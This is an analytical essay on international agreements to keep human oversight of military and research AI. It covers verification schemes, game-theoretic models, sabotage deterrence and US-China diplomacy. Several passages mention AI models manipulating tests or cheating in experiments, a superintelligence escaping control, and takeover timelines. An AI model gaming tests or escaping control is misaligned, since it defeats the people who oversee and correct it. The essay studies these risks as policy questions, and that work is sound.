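Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines 24 military technologies to find which are hardest to control. It considers how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Allowing inspections of a technology with many uses is risky because inspectors will see much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

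| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: agreements almost never succeed |

A plant that enriches uranium can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why states let them in. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right of the table, which they call the "dead zone" for arms control, and expect attempts to control military AI through international agreements to fail.

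Their verdict concerns agreements that restrict military uses and permit civilian ones. An agreement on human oversight could apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide which runs were military. But they would still have to tell supervised runs from unsupervised ones, and they would still see other secrets.

Governments can also make a technology easier to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe give an example in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground. This unintentionally made the two easy for observers to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe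 suggest states could similarly run military AI on separate hardware or give it technical markers. They want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to set such standards, and expect companies to join to keep access to profitable markets.

In their earlier paper, they also suggested regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess. Other states can observe a cyberattack even if they cannot inspect the system behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done. A late response may be acceptable for an intrusion into a computer network but would be useless against a superintelligence that had already escaped control.

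### Training runs and approval steps

Training the most powerful AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. Other states can look for these with satellites, informants and trade records. A requirement for human approval leaves no such traces. An engineer can switch it off in software and switch it back on before an inspector arrives. Even when it is on, the reviewer may be approving everything without reading it. A limit on the size of training runs is therefore easier to check than a promise of human oversight, although states give up more by accepting it.

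Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, studied what states could verify under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that militaries and spies would use AI for secret work. The first two would make physical traces less informative. These were their conclusions in July 2025:

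| Agreement | Verifiable at the time? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
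| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Intelligence operations cannot give a state reliable, continuous access to what happens inside a rival's data centres, so Harack and colleagues propose a way for states to prove that they are following the rules without revealing their data:

1. Equipment in a state's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without disclosing it.
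2. The two states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre whose contents neither can read.
3. The state under inspection submits its actual code and data there, and the string proves that they are the originals.
4. The other state's tests run on this material, and only the results leave the building.

Some advanced AI chips already have features that can produce such commitments. Adding new features would take years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that record network traffic. The devices could use older, simpler chips that both sides can examine, and might take only several months to design, build and install.

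Important parts of the scheme do not exist yet. Researchers still have to find out whether the equipment could withstand the most sophisticated cyberattacks, how to inspect a data centre's hardware thoroughly, and how to build a neutral centre that both sides would trust with their secrets. Exempting the best gaming chips from an agreement would leave another gap, because they are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the whole field as "nascent". If Christiano is right to fear an AI takeover within three years, much of this technology could arrive too late.

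It would also verify only part of what human oversight requires. A commitment could show that an AI agent waited for an approval signal before it continued, but not whether the person who sent the signal understood the request. To check that, inspectors would have to interview reviewers, or submit a dangerous experiment for approval and see whether anyone stopped it. Harack and colleagues consider such methods, which rely on people, too insecure and unreliable to support an agreement alone, but states could set them up fairly quickly and use them alongside technical checks.

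States can also limit how much inspections reveal. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles permitted highly intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period. The time limit worked because the two countries had destroyed the missiles, but oversight of AI would need checking for as long as AI remained dangerous.

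### Signals and pacts without trust

A state can also try to show its intentions through its actions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studies costly signals, which are gestures that require such a large sacrifice that a state planning to exploit its rival would be reluctant to make them. In 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw and disband large forces without waiting for the West.

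The RAND payoffs show how large a sacrifice such a signal has to involve. Suppose a sincere state puts *c* at 20, an exploiter puts it at 8, and a convincing signal would persuade the rival to keep its oversight instead of loosening it. The signal would raise the sincere state's payoff from 50 to 70, a gain of 20. It would raise the exploiter's payoff from 62 to 74, a gain of 12, because the exploiter would loosen its own oversight anyway. Only a sincere state would therefore make a sacrifice of between 12 and 20 to send the signal. An exploiter would also make a smaller sacrifice, so a speech would prove nothing, and even a sincere state would refuse a larger one.

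A state can best signal that it is keeping human oversight by doing something that would hurt it more if it were cheating. Admitting inspectors is an example, since any state that does so may expose other secrets, but a cheat also risks being caught. But Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that reputations change slowly and that a suspicious rival will usually find some action that confirms its fears. One drastic option he discusses is for a state to leave its AI facilities open to attack, so that its rival can punish a betrayal. This reassures the rival only if its attack could do enough damage. The United States would find it hard to arrange that level of vulnerability, because it has many data centres and private companies own most of them.

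Others think the two countries don't need to trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on what each will slow or stop when those signs appear. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing. Wagman, who used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

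In the formula above, this amounts to raising *d* until a state needs very little trust. Two governments can sign the proposal without agreeing on how likely disaster is, and neither has to slow down until a warning sign appears. But outsiders can observe a country's computing much more easily than they can observe how much research its AI does alone. The brakes would also have to work just when the technology was becoming decisive, which is when a state would gain most from cheating.

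### Retaliation before a decisive event

The earlier formula assumes that a state can respond in time. Abraham and colleagues examine this assumption in a multi-round version of their model. In each round, there is a probability *p* that the decisive AI does not arrive and the race continues. Meanwhile, the states earn smaller returns from the AI they already have. Each gets *C* in a round when both are careful, and a state that hurries while its rival is careful gets *F*.

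In the simplest variant, each state chooses one pace at the start and keeps it. Both can then remain careful if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*g* − *c*) < *C* − *F*

If *g* is 12 and *c* is 8, hurrying alone is worth 4 when the decisive AI arrives. If *p* is 0.9, the states can expect nine rounds of smaller returns before then, so mutual care has to be worth about 0.44 more per round to a state than hurrying alone. If *p* is 0.5, they can expect only one such round, and mutual care has to be worth 4 more in that round.

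This condition doesn't depend on retaliation, since neither state can change its pace. It is met only if being careful brings enough benefit in the meantime, and often it won't, because a company that works faster can usually sell better products sooner. If *F* is larger than *C*, a prisoner's dilemma remains one however long the race lasts. Governments could change this by giving each other benefits, such as access to chips, for as long as both stay careful. Mueller likewise thinks rewards work best when they continue and depend on good behaviour.

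Retaliation enters through a strategy called grim trigger, under which both states are careful until one hurries, and from then on both hurry for good. To see its effect alone, suppose that the smaller returns are the same whatever the states do. A cheat benefits from its speed only if the decisive AI arrives before its rival reacts, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Either way it suffers the harm *c*. Cheating therefore does not pay if

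*c* > (1 − *p*)*g*

With *g* at 12 and *c* at 8, this holds whenever *p* is above one third. Retaliation can therefore keep both states careful in a prisoner's dilemma even if care brings no reward in the meantime. The threshold for *p* is the same as the earlier one for *d* because *p* is now the chance that the response comes in time.

Grim trigger assumes that a state sees a violation after one round. If the violation stays hidden for *n* rounds, the chance that the decisive AI arrives before the violation is discovered rises to 1 − *p*ⁿ. The table shows how long detection can be delayed before the threat of retaliation stops deterring violations, again with *g* at 12 and *c* at 8.

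| Chance that the decisive AI does not arrive in a round (*p*) | Extra return that care must earn per round without retaliation | Longest delay at which retaliation still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 21 rounds |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 10 rounds |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 3 rounds |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 1 round |
| 0.30 | 9.33 | Retaliation fails |

Short timelines therefore make good monitoring more valuable and leave less time to build it. They also count against Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. Such a race would shorten that period, but it would also reduce *p* and so weaken the threat of retaliation. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, objects that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners.

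In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of lasting punishment deters cheating. Here the decisive AI ends the game, so a cheat that wins is never punished. The chance of its arrival will probably also rise as the technology advances, a complication that Abraham and colleagues leave for future work. If both states know that *p* will eventually fall below one third and stay there, they will loosen oversight at that point whatever happened before. Being careful in the previous round can't prevent this, so they will loosen oversight in that round too, and by the same reasoning cooperation unravels back to the first round. In an assurance game it does not unravel, because each state prefers to be careful alongside a careful rival even in the last round.

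Under grim trigger, a single false alarm would also end an agreement that nobody had broken. If inspections produce a false alarm in 5 percent of years, the chance of at least one false alarm over a decade is about 40 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) devotes an appendix to how states might deal with ambiguous findings. A limited punishment would make mistakes less harmful but would deter less. The threat of permanent retaliation may not be believable, since the state that carries it out suffers too. After a violation, both states could raise their payoffs from 62 to 70 by returning to oversight, so a state may cheat because it expects its rival to forgive it.

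### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might spoil training runs with covert operations or physically damage data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and hope the threat will deter any state from trying. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that they claim both that states are already in this situation and that governments should make it more stable.

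The threat of sabotage can support oversight only if a state would lose neither too little nor too much by carrying it out. In the RAND example with *c* at 8, a careful state with a hasty rival expects a payoff of 50. If sabotage ended the rival's haste and restored even odds, the state would get 70, a gain of 20. But it might also gain by sabotaging a careful rival. If that raised its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, it would gain 12.

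The harm a state expects to suffer from sabotaging a rival includes retaliation and the risk of war. If the expected harm is below 12, the state will attack whether or not its rival is careful, so being careful does not protect the rival. If it is above 20, the state will not attack even a careless rival, so its threat is not credible. The threat gives the rival a reason to keep its oversight only when the expected harm is between these limits. With *c* at 20, the upper limit rises to 32, because the saboteur also prevents a greater shared danger.

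In Root's one-shot game, sabotage is so attractive that the United States and China both choose it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make carrying it out unnecessary, but a threat cannot deter a rival that expects an attack whatever it does. Root also finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, whereas it can help states cooperate in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so repeated interaction does not guarantee restraint.

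Other critics think sabotage would be too risky or wouldn't work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a follow-up to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's 2025 critique *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Mueller notes in his chapter that a few physical strikes with low casualties wouldn't be enough to cripple America's AI industry, and that America's nuclear and conventional forces discourage larger attacks. Smaller operations are easier to hide or deny, but they may do less damage.

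A saboteur also has to know when to act. That requires much the same information about a rival's data centres as verifying a treaty would, but without the rival's cooperation. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres or spread them out, which makes it harder for others to see whether it is being careful.

An "aggressive bid" for dominance is also hard to define. Mueller explains that an explicit red line makes a threat more believable but lets the opponent see how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike such commitments and have often failed to act on them. Human oversight makes the line especially hard to choose. Rivals that respond to rapid progress or great computing power may attack a careful front-runner, while rivals that respond to loosened oversight have to detect a software change that leaves no physical trace.

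The danger of escalation is greatest when a state thinks it is about to lose the AI race. It may accept the loss of its own AI industry if it can destroy a stronger one. Mueller therefore expects that deterring such an attack would require threatening more than the attacker's AI, which makes a wider war more likely. He notes that strategic desperation led Japan to start a disastrous war in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race.

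James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks such despair would be mistaken. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because the attack would be extremely complex, nobody could test it realistically, and the defender could use decoys and other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a state that loses the race can still deter an invasion. But leaders act on what they believe, even when it is wrong. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, though companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

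Defences against sabotage can interfere with reassurance, because a state cannot protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them vulnerable to prove its good faith. Mueller sees less conflict with reassurance in getting better at identifying attackers and making the AI industry more resilient. Both measures make sabotage less attractive without threatening the rival. Resilience is also central to the strategy he proposed with Frelinger.

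## Nuclear launch, battlefield weapons, cyber defence and AI research compared

Human oversight delays a state by a few minutes in some settings and could make it lose the whole race in others, so neither the handicap argument nor the shared-interest argument can hold for every use of AI. Nuclear launch, battlefield weapons, cyber defence and AI research differ in how much speed a state gains by removing the human, who suffers when the system fails, whether a second careless state adds to the danger, and whether rivals can observe restraint.

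### Nuclear launch

Removing the human from a nuclear launch saves minutes, which matter mainly to a state that would lose its missiles if it didn't fire them before an enemy strike landed. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that American and Russian forces should be able to retaliate after a first strike. But a large strike would put either country at a severe disadvantage, which tempts both to launch on warning of an attack. The temptation is strongest with missiles in fixed silos, whereas those on submarines at sea can be held back.

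Waiting is valuable because warnings can be wrong. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even. But he distrusted the new system, he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016), Scharre asked what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place and answered, "Whatever it was programmed to do." A modern AI model might reason as Petrov did, but Scharre points out that nobody has data on real surprise attacks to test it with.

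A rough calculation shows how little error a state can tolerate in an automated launch system. Suppose a convincing false alarm that an officer would dismiss occurs once every 20 years, and an automated system launches in response to one in ten of them. Automation then adds a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war each year, or 14 percent over 30 years. Automation makes sense only if it reduces the yearly chance of a surprise attack by more than 0.5 percentage points. A state whose submarines already deter such an attack is unlikely to see that large a reduction.

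If a rival automates its launch too, the chance of an accidental war over 30 years rises to 26 percent. A fault in one country's sensors has little to do with a fault in the other's, so the second state to automate adds almost as much risk as the first. A state should therefore keep a human in charge whatever its rival does, so nuclear launch is most plausibly a harmony game.

Scharre reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He argues that if automated launch is unwise, it remains unwise when a rival adopts it. He compares it with biological weapons, which the United States has given up even though other countries may have small secret programmes. His argument matters because a state would struggle to check whether a rival had automated its launches. No state will let foreigners inspect its nuclear operations, and a human approval step is much harder to see than a missile silo.

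Official behaviour fits a harmony game fairly well. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes a 2025 pledge by the head of US Strategic Command to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) finds that Washington and Beijing are both concerned about AI in nuclear decisions even while they compete. According to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026), governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a launch decided by an algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

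Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for automation in 2019, in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States and land-based missiles about 30 minutes, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes to respond. They fear that a president could not decide in that time, and that an enemy who knew this might attack. They suggest that the president choose the responses in advance and let AI detect an attack, select one of them and order it. A reply in War on the Rocks called the idea "a recipe for disaster".

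Even if Lowther and McGiffin are right that the time to respond to an attack is shrinking, a state has alternatives to automated retaliation. It can move its missiles onto trucks and trains so that more of them survive. Lowther and McGiffin list this option but object that it would mean a radical change of plans and accepting many American deaths in a first strike. Automated retaliation wouldn't save those people either, unless it deterred the attack. A state that fears an attack would kill its president can arrange for another person to take over. According to another essay in War on the Rocks, the Soviet system Perimeter would have passed launch authority to a lower-level official if it detected an attack and could not reach the leadership.

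The verdict would change for a state that no longer expected its nuclear forces to survive. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that more countries might adopt "dead hand" systems if advanced AI seemed about to neutralise nuclear arsenals. Scharre, like Fearon, thinks a disarming strike is extremely unlikely to work. But a defender might still feel vulnerable, and Scharre thinks this fear partly explains China's nuclear build-up. A state could also automate its nuclear launch to convince a rival that it will not back down, which would turn the situation into a game of chicken.

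### Battlefield weapons

Decades ago, armed forces stopped requiring human approval for every shot against targets that come too fast for people to respond. A warship that waits for a person to approve each interception may sink. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on ships, the Patriot air defence system and Harpy-type loitering munitions, all of which can select and attack targets by themselves under defined conditions.

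Restraint has little benefit for defences of this kind. If two rival navies both automate their missile defences, the crews on both sides are probably safer than if neither does. Each navy would still prefer to be the only one with such defences, but both prefer mutual automation to mutual delay, which makes this a deadlock in the game theory sense.

Attack weapons are harder to judge. Autonomy brings a large gain when an enemy jams the link between a drone and its pilot, because the drone can still finish its mission. Yet armies can get part of this gain without letting the weapon choose whom to attack. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, where most systems use autonomy to navigate through jamming or steer towards a target at the end of a flight. Armies are most tempted to let a weapon choose its targets when the targets move and the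 operator cannot communicate with the weapon at all.

When a weapon fails, its owner's forces are often among the first victims. In two of their 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing all three people aboard. The computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and the operator approved the shot. In the F-18 case, the operator responded to a false missile alarm by readying the battery, without realising that it would then fire automatically.

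Scharre's CNAS report argues that full autonomy could make such accidents much worse. Identical weapons may all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas soldiers in the same situation make different ones. After the Patriot accidents, operators quickly regained control and halted the system. A weapon that nobody could stop might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of ammunition.

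Accidents that harm only the weapons' owner do not necessarily make restraint worthwhile. Suppose a state gains 12 and its rival loses 12 when the state removes the human from its attack weapons, but the resulting accidents lower the owner's payoff by 4. If neither side does it, both get zero. A state that does it alone gets 8 and the other gets −12. If both do it, the advantages cancel out and each gets −4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, however careful the rival is. Each side would rather accept a few accidents of its own than face faster weapons with slower ones.

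Scharre's "flash war" is a further danger, which arises only when both sides automate. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes after an automated program sold shares unusually fast and high-speed trading programs reacted to one another. Analysts still dispute the causes, but these programs at least made the crash worse. Two automated forces could escalate in a similar way, each responding to the other before a commander understood what had happened. Stock exchanges have since introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but in a war nobody has the authority to halt both sides.

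If the added danger of a flash war lowers each state's payoff by 5 in the example above, mutual automation yields −9 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers each payoff by 15, mutual automation yields −19, which is worse than the −12 from holding back alone, so the game becomes chicken. Fear of a flash war can therefore make a state keep humans in control when its rival does not, but it also rewards the state that automates first, since the other must then hold back to avoid the worst outcome. The two sides would need an agreement to prevent this, and it would be hard to verify because rivals can hardly see whether a drone is waiting for a human command.

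Physical distance still gives people some time. Missiles may need 20 minutes to arrive, and Scharre expects an exchange of missile salvos to take hours. He thinks it may be 30 or 40 years before large-scale military operations move too fast for humans to control. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military competition over AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race but could still reduce human control over war. States can feel pressure to act faster even if they don't increase their spending each year.

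### Cyber defence

Cyberattacks leave people almost no time to react, however far away the attacker is. Scharre notes that Russian cyberattacks have taken down some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and he expects attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner in cyberspace than on the ground. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a few years ago AI could suggest ways into a network but people had to carry out the attack. Now AI can run an attack from beginning to end.

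If a person must approve every response to a cyberattack, the attacker may take over the network before anyone answers. Isolating an infected computer or blocking a suspicious login is also easy to undo, and a mistake mostly inconveniences the defender's own staff. A false alarm at a hospital or power station could do much more harm, which gives the operator a reason to keep a person in charge of some shutdowns, but that risk gives a rival state no reason to want a treaty.

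Criminals and other third parties attack both states, so both gain if they both automate defences inside their own networks. A state might gain even more if its rival's defences stayed slow, but both would still prefer mutual automation to mutual delay, so this is again a deadlock. A second state's automated defence adds little danger as long as it stays inside that state's own systems. Outsiders cannot easily see how much human checking it gets, but that hardly matters for this kind of defence.

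Automated counterattacks cross that boundary. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which draws on the work of former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, gives the example of an AI that blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid. If nobody checks the attribution, the United States retaliates against the wrong nuclear power. Both states could be harmed, and Russia would not know whether a person had ordered the attack.

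Speed still has some value for an attacker. A cyber weapon often relies on a particular software flaw and becomes useless once the target repairs it, so a state may feel pressure to use the weapon before then. But a government that wants to punish an attack can usually wait long enough to find out who was responsible. If it fears a mistaken war more than it values the hours that automation would save, it prefers to keep people in charge of counterattacks when its rival does too. It may abandon that restraint if it expects the rival to disable its cyber weapons first. Cross-border attacks are therefore most plausibly an assurance game.

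Some experts in both countries have made a similar distinction. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that if an AI system launched a military cyber operation or interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the proposals include human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. They would still allow automated defence, which makes them easier to accept than a general demand for human approval.

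### AI research

Of these four areas, AI research matters most to the dispute over human oversight, because a failure may cause global harm and the advantage from moving faster may compound. A faster drone, by contrast, gives an advantage only until the rival builds one too.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments, a skill they call experimental research taste. They used eight open-ended tasks, such as training a language model or choosing its training data. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its results with the best human attempt at each task, drawn from 24 experts who had the same coding help and the same limit of 40 hours of computing.

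Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower end is above human level. At 2.3 times the efficiency, the model would need about 17 hours to match a result that took a human 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

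The results support predictions of runaway progress less than the headline figure suggests. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0 was about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Most real research lacks a clear score, and it often needs far more than one chip.

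Jaffe and Sherburn also found no truly new component in any AI solution. The human experts produced none either, so this does not show that people were more inventive. The best human experts did have one clear advantage: they measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A human reviewer who asked for a repeat might therefore stop a laboratory from building on a chance result.

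TasteVal measures what a laboratory gains when AI replaces a person who designs experiments, not how much human review of those experiments would slow the work. But its results suggest how that delay could grow relative to the work. If work stopped for two hours while a person reviewed each project, a 17.4-hour project would take 11.5 percent longer. If the AI's efficiency then doubled twice, the project would take 4.3 hours before review, and the same review would add 46 percent. On the recent trend, that would happen within six months.

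This is the strongest evidence for the handicap argument across the four cases. A fixed amount of human review sets a state back further as its AI improves, and the setback can compound if each delay postpones a better research system. In a rough calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model. The estimated chance that better research taste alone would make AI progress self-reinforcing rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that research at leading companies improves at the same rate as their small tasks.

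The laboratory can limit the delay by reviewing one project while the next one runs, or by stopping only before large training runs and changes to safeguards. The number of reviews then depends on how many important decisions the laboratory makes rather than how many experiments its AI can run. If most of the danger comes from a few decisions, a careful state can keep most of the safety while losing much less speed.

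A failure in AI research could harm everyone. Whether a second careless state adds to that danger depends on whether the first superintelligence settles the outcome. Outsiders can see some of a rival's chips and data centres, but they can't see whether anyone reads what the AI proposes.

The most plausible game is an assurance game that requires a lot of trust, if review removes more expected harm than the lost speed is worth. Compounding makes that condition harder to meet. In the earlier example, with a shared harm of 20, the game became a prisoner's dilemma once a careful state's chance of beating a hasty one fell below one sixth. Nobody knows how close real laboratories are to that point.

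### When the human adds no safety

All these comparisons assume that human involvement reduces the danger. Danzig doubts this in *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), where he judges keeping humans in the loop to be "of little and declining benefit", mainly because people cannot reliably control technologies that are complex, opaque and new.

A commander who sees the battlefield only through a computer's analysis has no independent way to check it. Operators may also accept the computer's answer out of habit, which psychologists call automation bias. The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado had the final say, but an Army investigation criticised the Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks come from how people use AI and from their overreliance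 on it.

If the human reviewer approves everything, *c* in the RAND model is zero, and a state gains by dropping the approval step whether or not its rival keeps one. A treaty that required such approvals would slow both states without protecting either. Danzig's objection is therefore a good argument against some rules that governments call human oversight.

Danzig accepts that loss of control is a shared danger, but he doubts that a person at the end of the process is the right protection and would build safeguards into the machine from the start. His doubts are a weaker argument for ignoring the danger itself. He warns that technological superiority is not the same as security, because deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents. He expects the American national security establishment to lose control of some of what it creates, and he wants the United States to help its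 opponents reduce their own accidents.

Experience with Patriot and Aegis suggests that human oversight can also work better or worse depending on its design. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that training, doctrine and procedures affect how much operators defer to a machine. Efforts to reduce this bias can succeed, though accidents remain possible under stress. John Hawley, who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS in 2017 that the technology may be the easiest part to fix and the human side is often the hardest. A government that buys better software without training its operators may therefore gain little safety.

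The Patriot case also shows that approving an action and being able to stop the system are different safeguards. Operator approval did not prevent the first accident, and putting the batteries on standby afterwards did not prevent the second. But Scharre credits the operators' power to halt the system with preventing many more accidents. For weapons that fire in seconds, a reliable way to halt them may protect more people than having an operator approve every shot.

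Reviewers can spend their time on the decisions that matter most. A reviewer who handles 480 requests in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. If only the 24 most consequential requests go to the reviewer, each gets 20 minutes. But the AI should not decide by itself which requests are important, because the reviewer would then not see the dangers it misjudged. Fixed rules are safer. They could require a person to approve any attack on another country's network, any change to the AI's monitoring and any large training run.

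Checking after the event can also save time. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor search every completed run for cheating, then examined the flagged solutions themselves. These checks did not delay the experiments, but they would miss any cheating the auditor failed to recognise, and a check after a nuclear launch would come too late. For launch decisions, Scharre suggests using AI to help the officer question an alarm, rather than to recommend an attack, by looking for reasons it might be false, such as a training tape in the system or a research rocket.

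### The most plausible games

These verdicts are judgements about payoffs that nobody has measured. *GT-HarmBench* used a language model to identify which of six standard games could describe each of 604 strategic AI risks, and the model chose three per risk on average. The table therefore separates uses of AI that people often discuss together and gives the fact that would do most to change each verdict.

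| Case | Gain from removing the human | Who suffers from a failure | Most plausible game | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Small if retaliatory forces survive | Both states | Harmony game | A state's forces or chain of command could not survive a first strike |
| Battlefield: missile defence | Large | Mostly the owner and nearby forces | Deadlock | Automated defences often start fights between the two sides |
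| Battlefield: attack weapons | Large under jamming or against fast targets | Mostly people near the fighting | Prisoner's dilemma | A flash war is likely and costly enough to make the game chicken |
| Cyber: defence of a state's own networks | Large | Mostly the owner | Deadlock | The defences act outside the owner's networks |
| Cyber: attacks across borders | Moderate, because flaws may soon be repaired | Possibly both states | Assurance game | A state would lose its ability to respond if it waited |
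| AI research | Possibly compounding | Possibly everyone | Assurance game with high required trust | Review costs so much speed that a careful state has little chance of winning |

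## What the United States, China and Britain have said and done

If the verdicts in the previous section are right, governments should find it easy to promise human control of nuclear launches and hard to promise it for attack weapons or AI research. Their record from November 2024 to early December 2026 looks much like that. But the record is thin, consisting largely of short statements after summits, and Washington and Beijing often describe the same meeting differently.

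### The 2024 statement and the Washington summit

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout that Lonergan quotes. This wording covers only the decision itself, so it still allows AI to detect an attack, judge whether it is real and recommend a response. A president who had a few minutes to decide and only a computer's advice would still count as in control.

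By September 2026, Donald Trump was discussing AI with Xi too. Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. But Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and quotes him as adding, "That is China's position also."

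The summit produced an agreement to hold talks but set no limits on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed a channel for AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

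The "Super Intelligence" in the dialogue's name is the Trump administration's term for all AI, so the two governments did not necessarily agree to discuss machines far more intelligent than people. The White House said that China had agreed to use the term too, but in China's English-language account of the next summit, Xi talks about "artificial intelligence".

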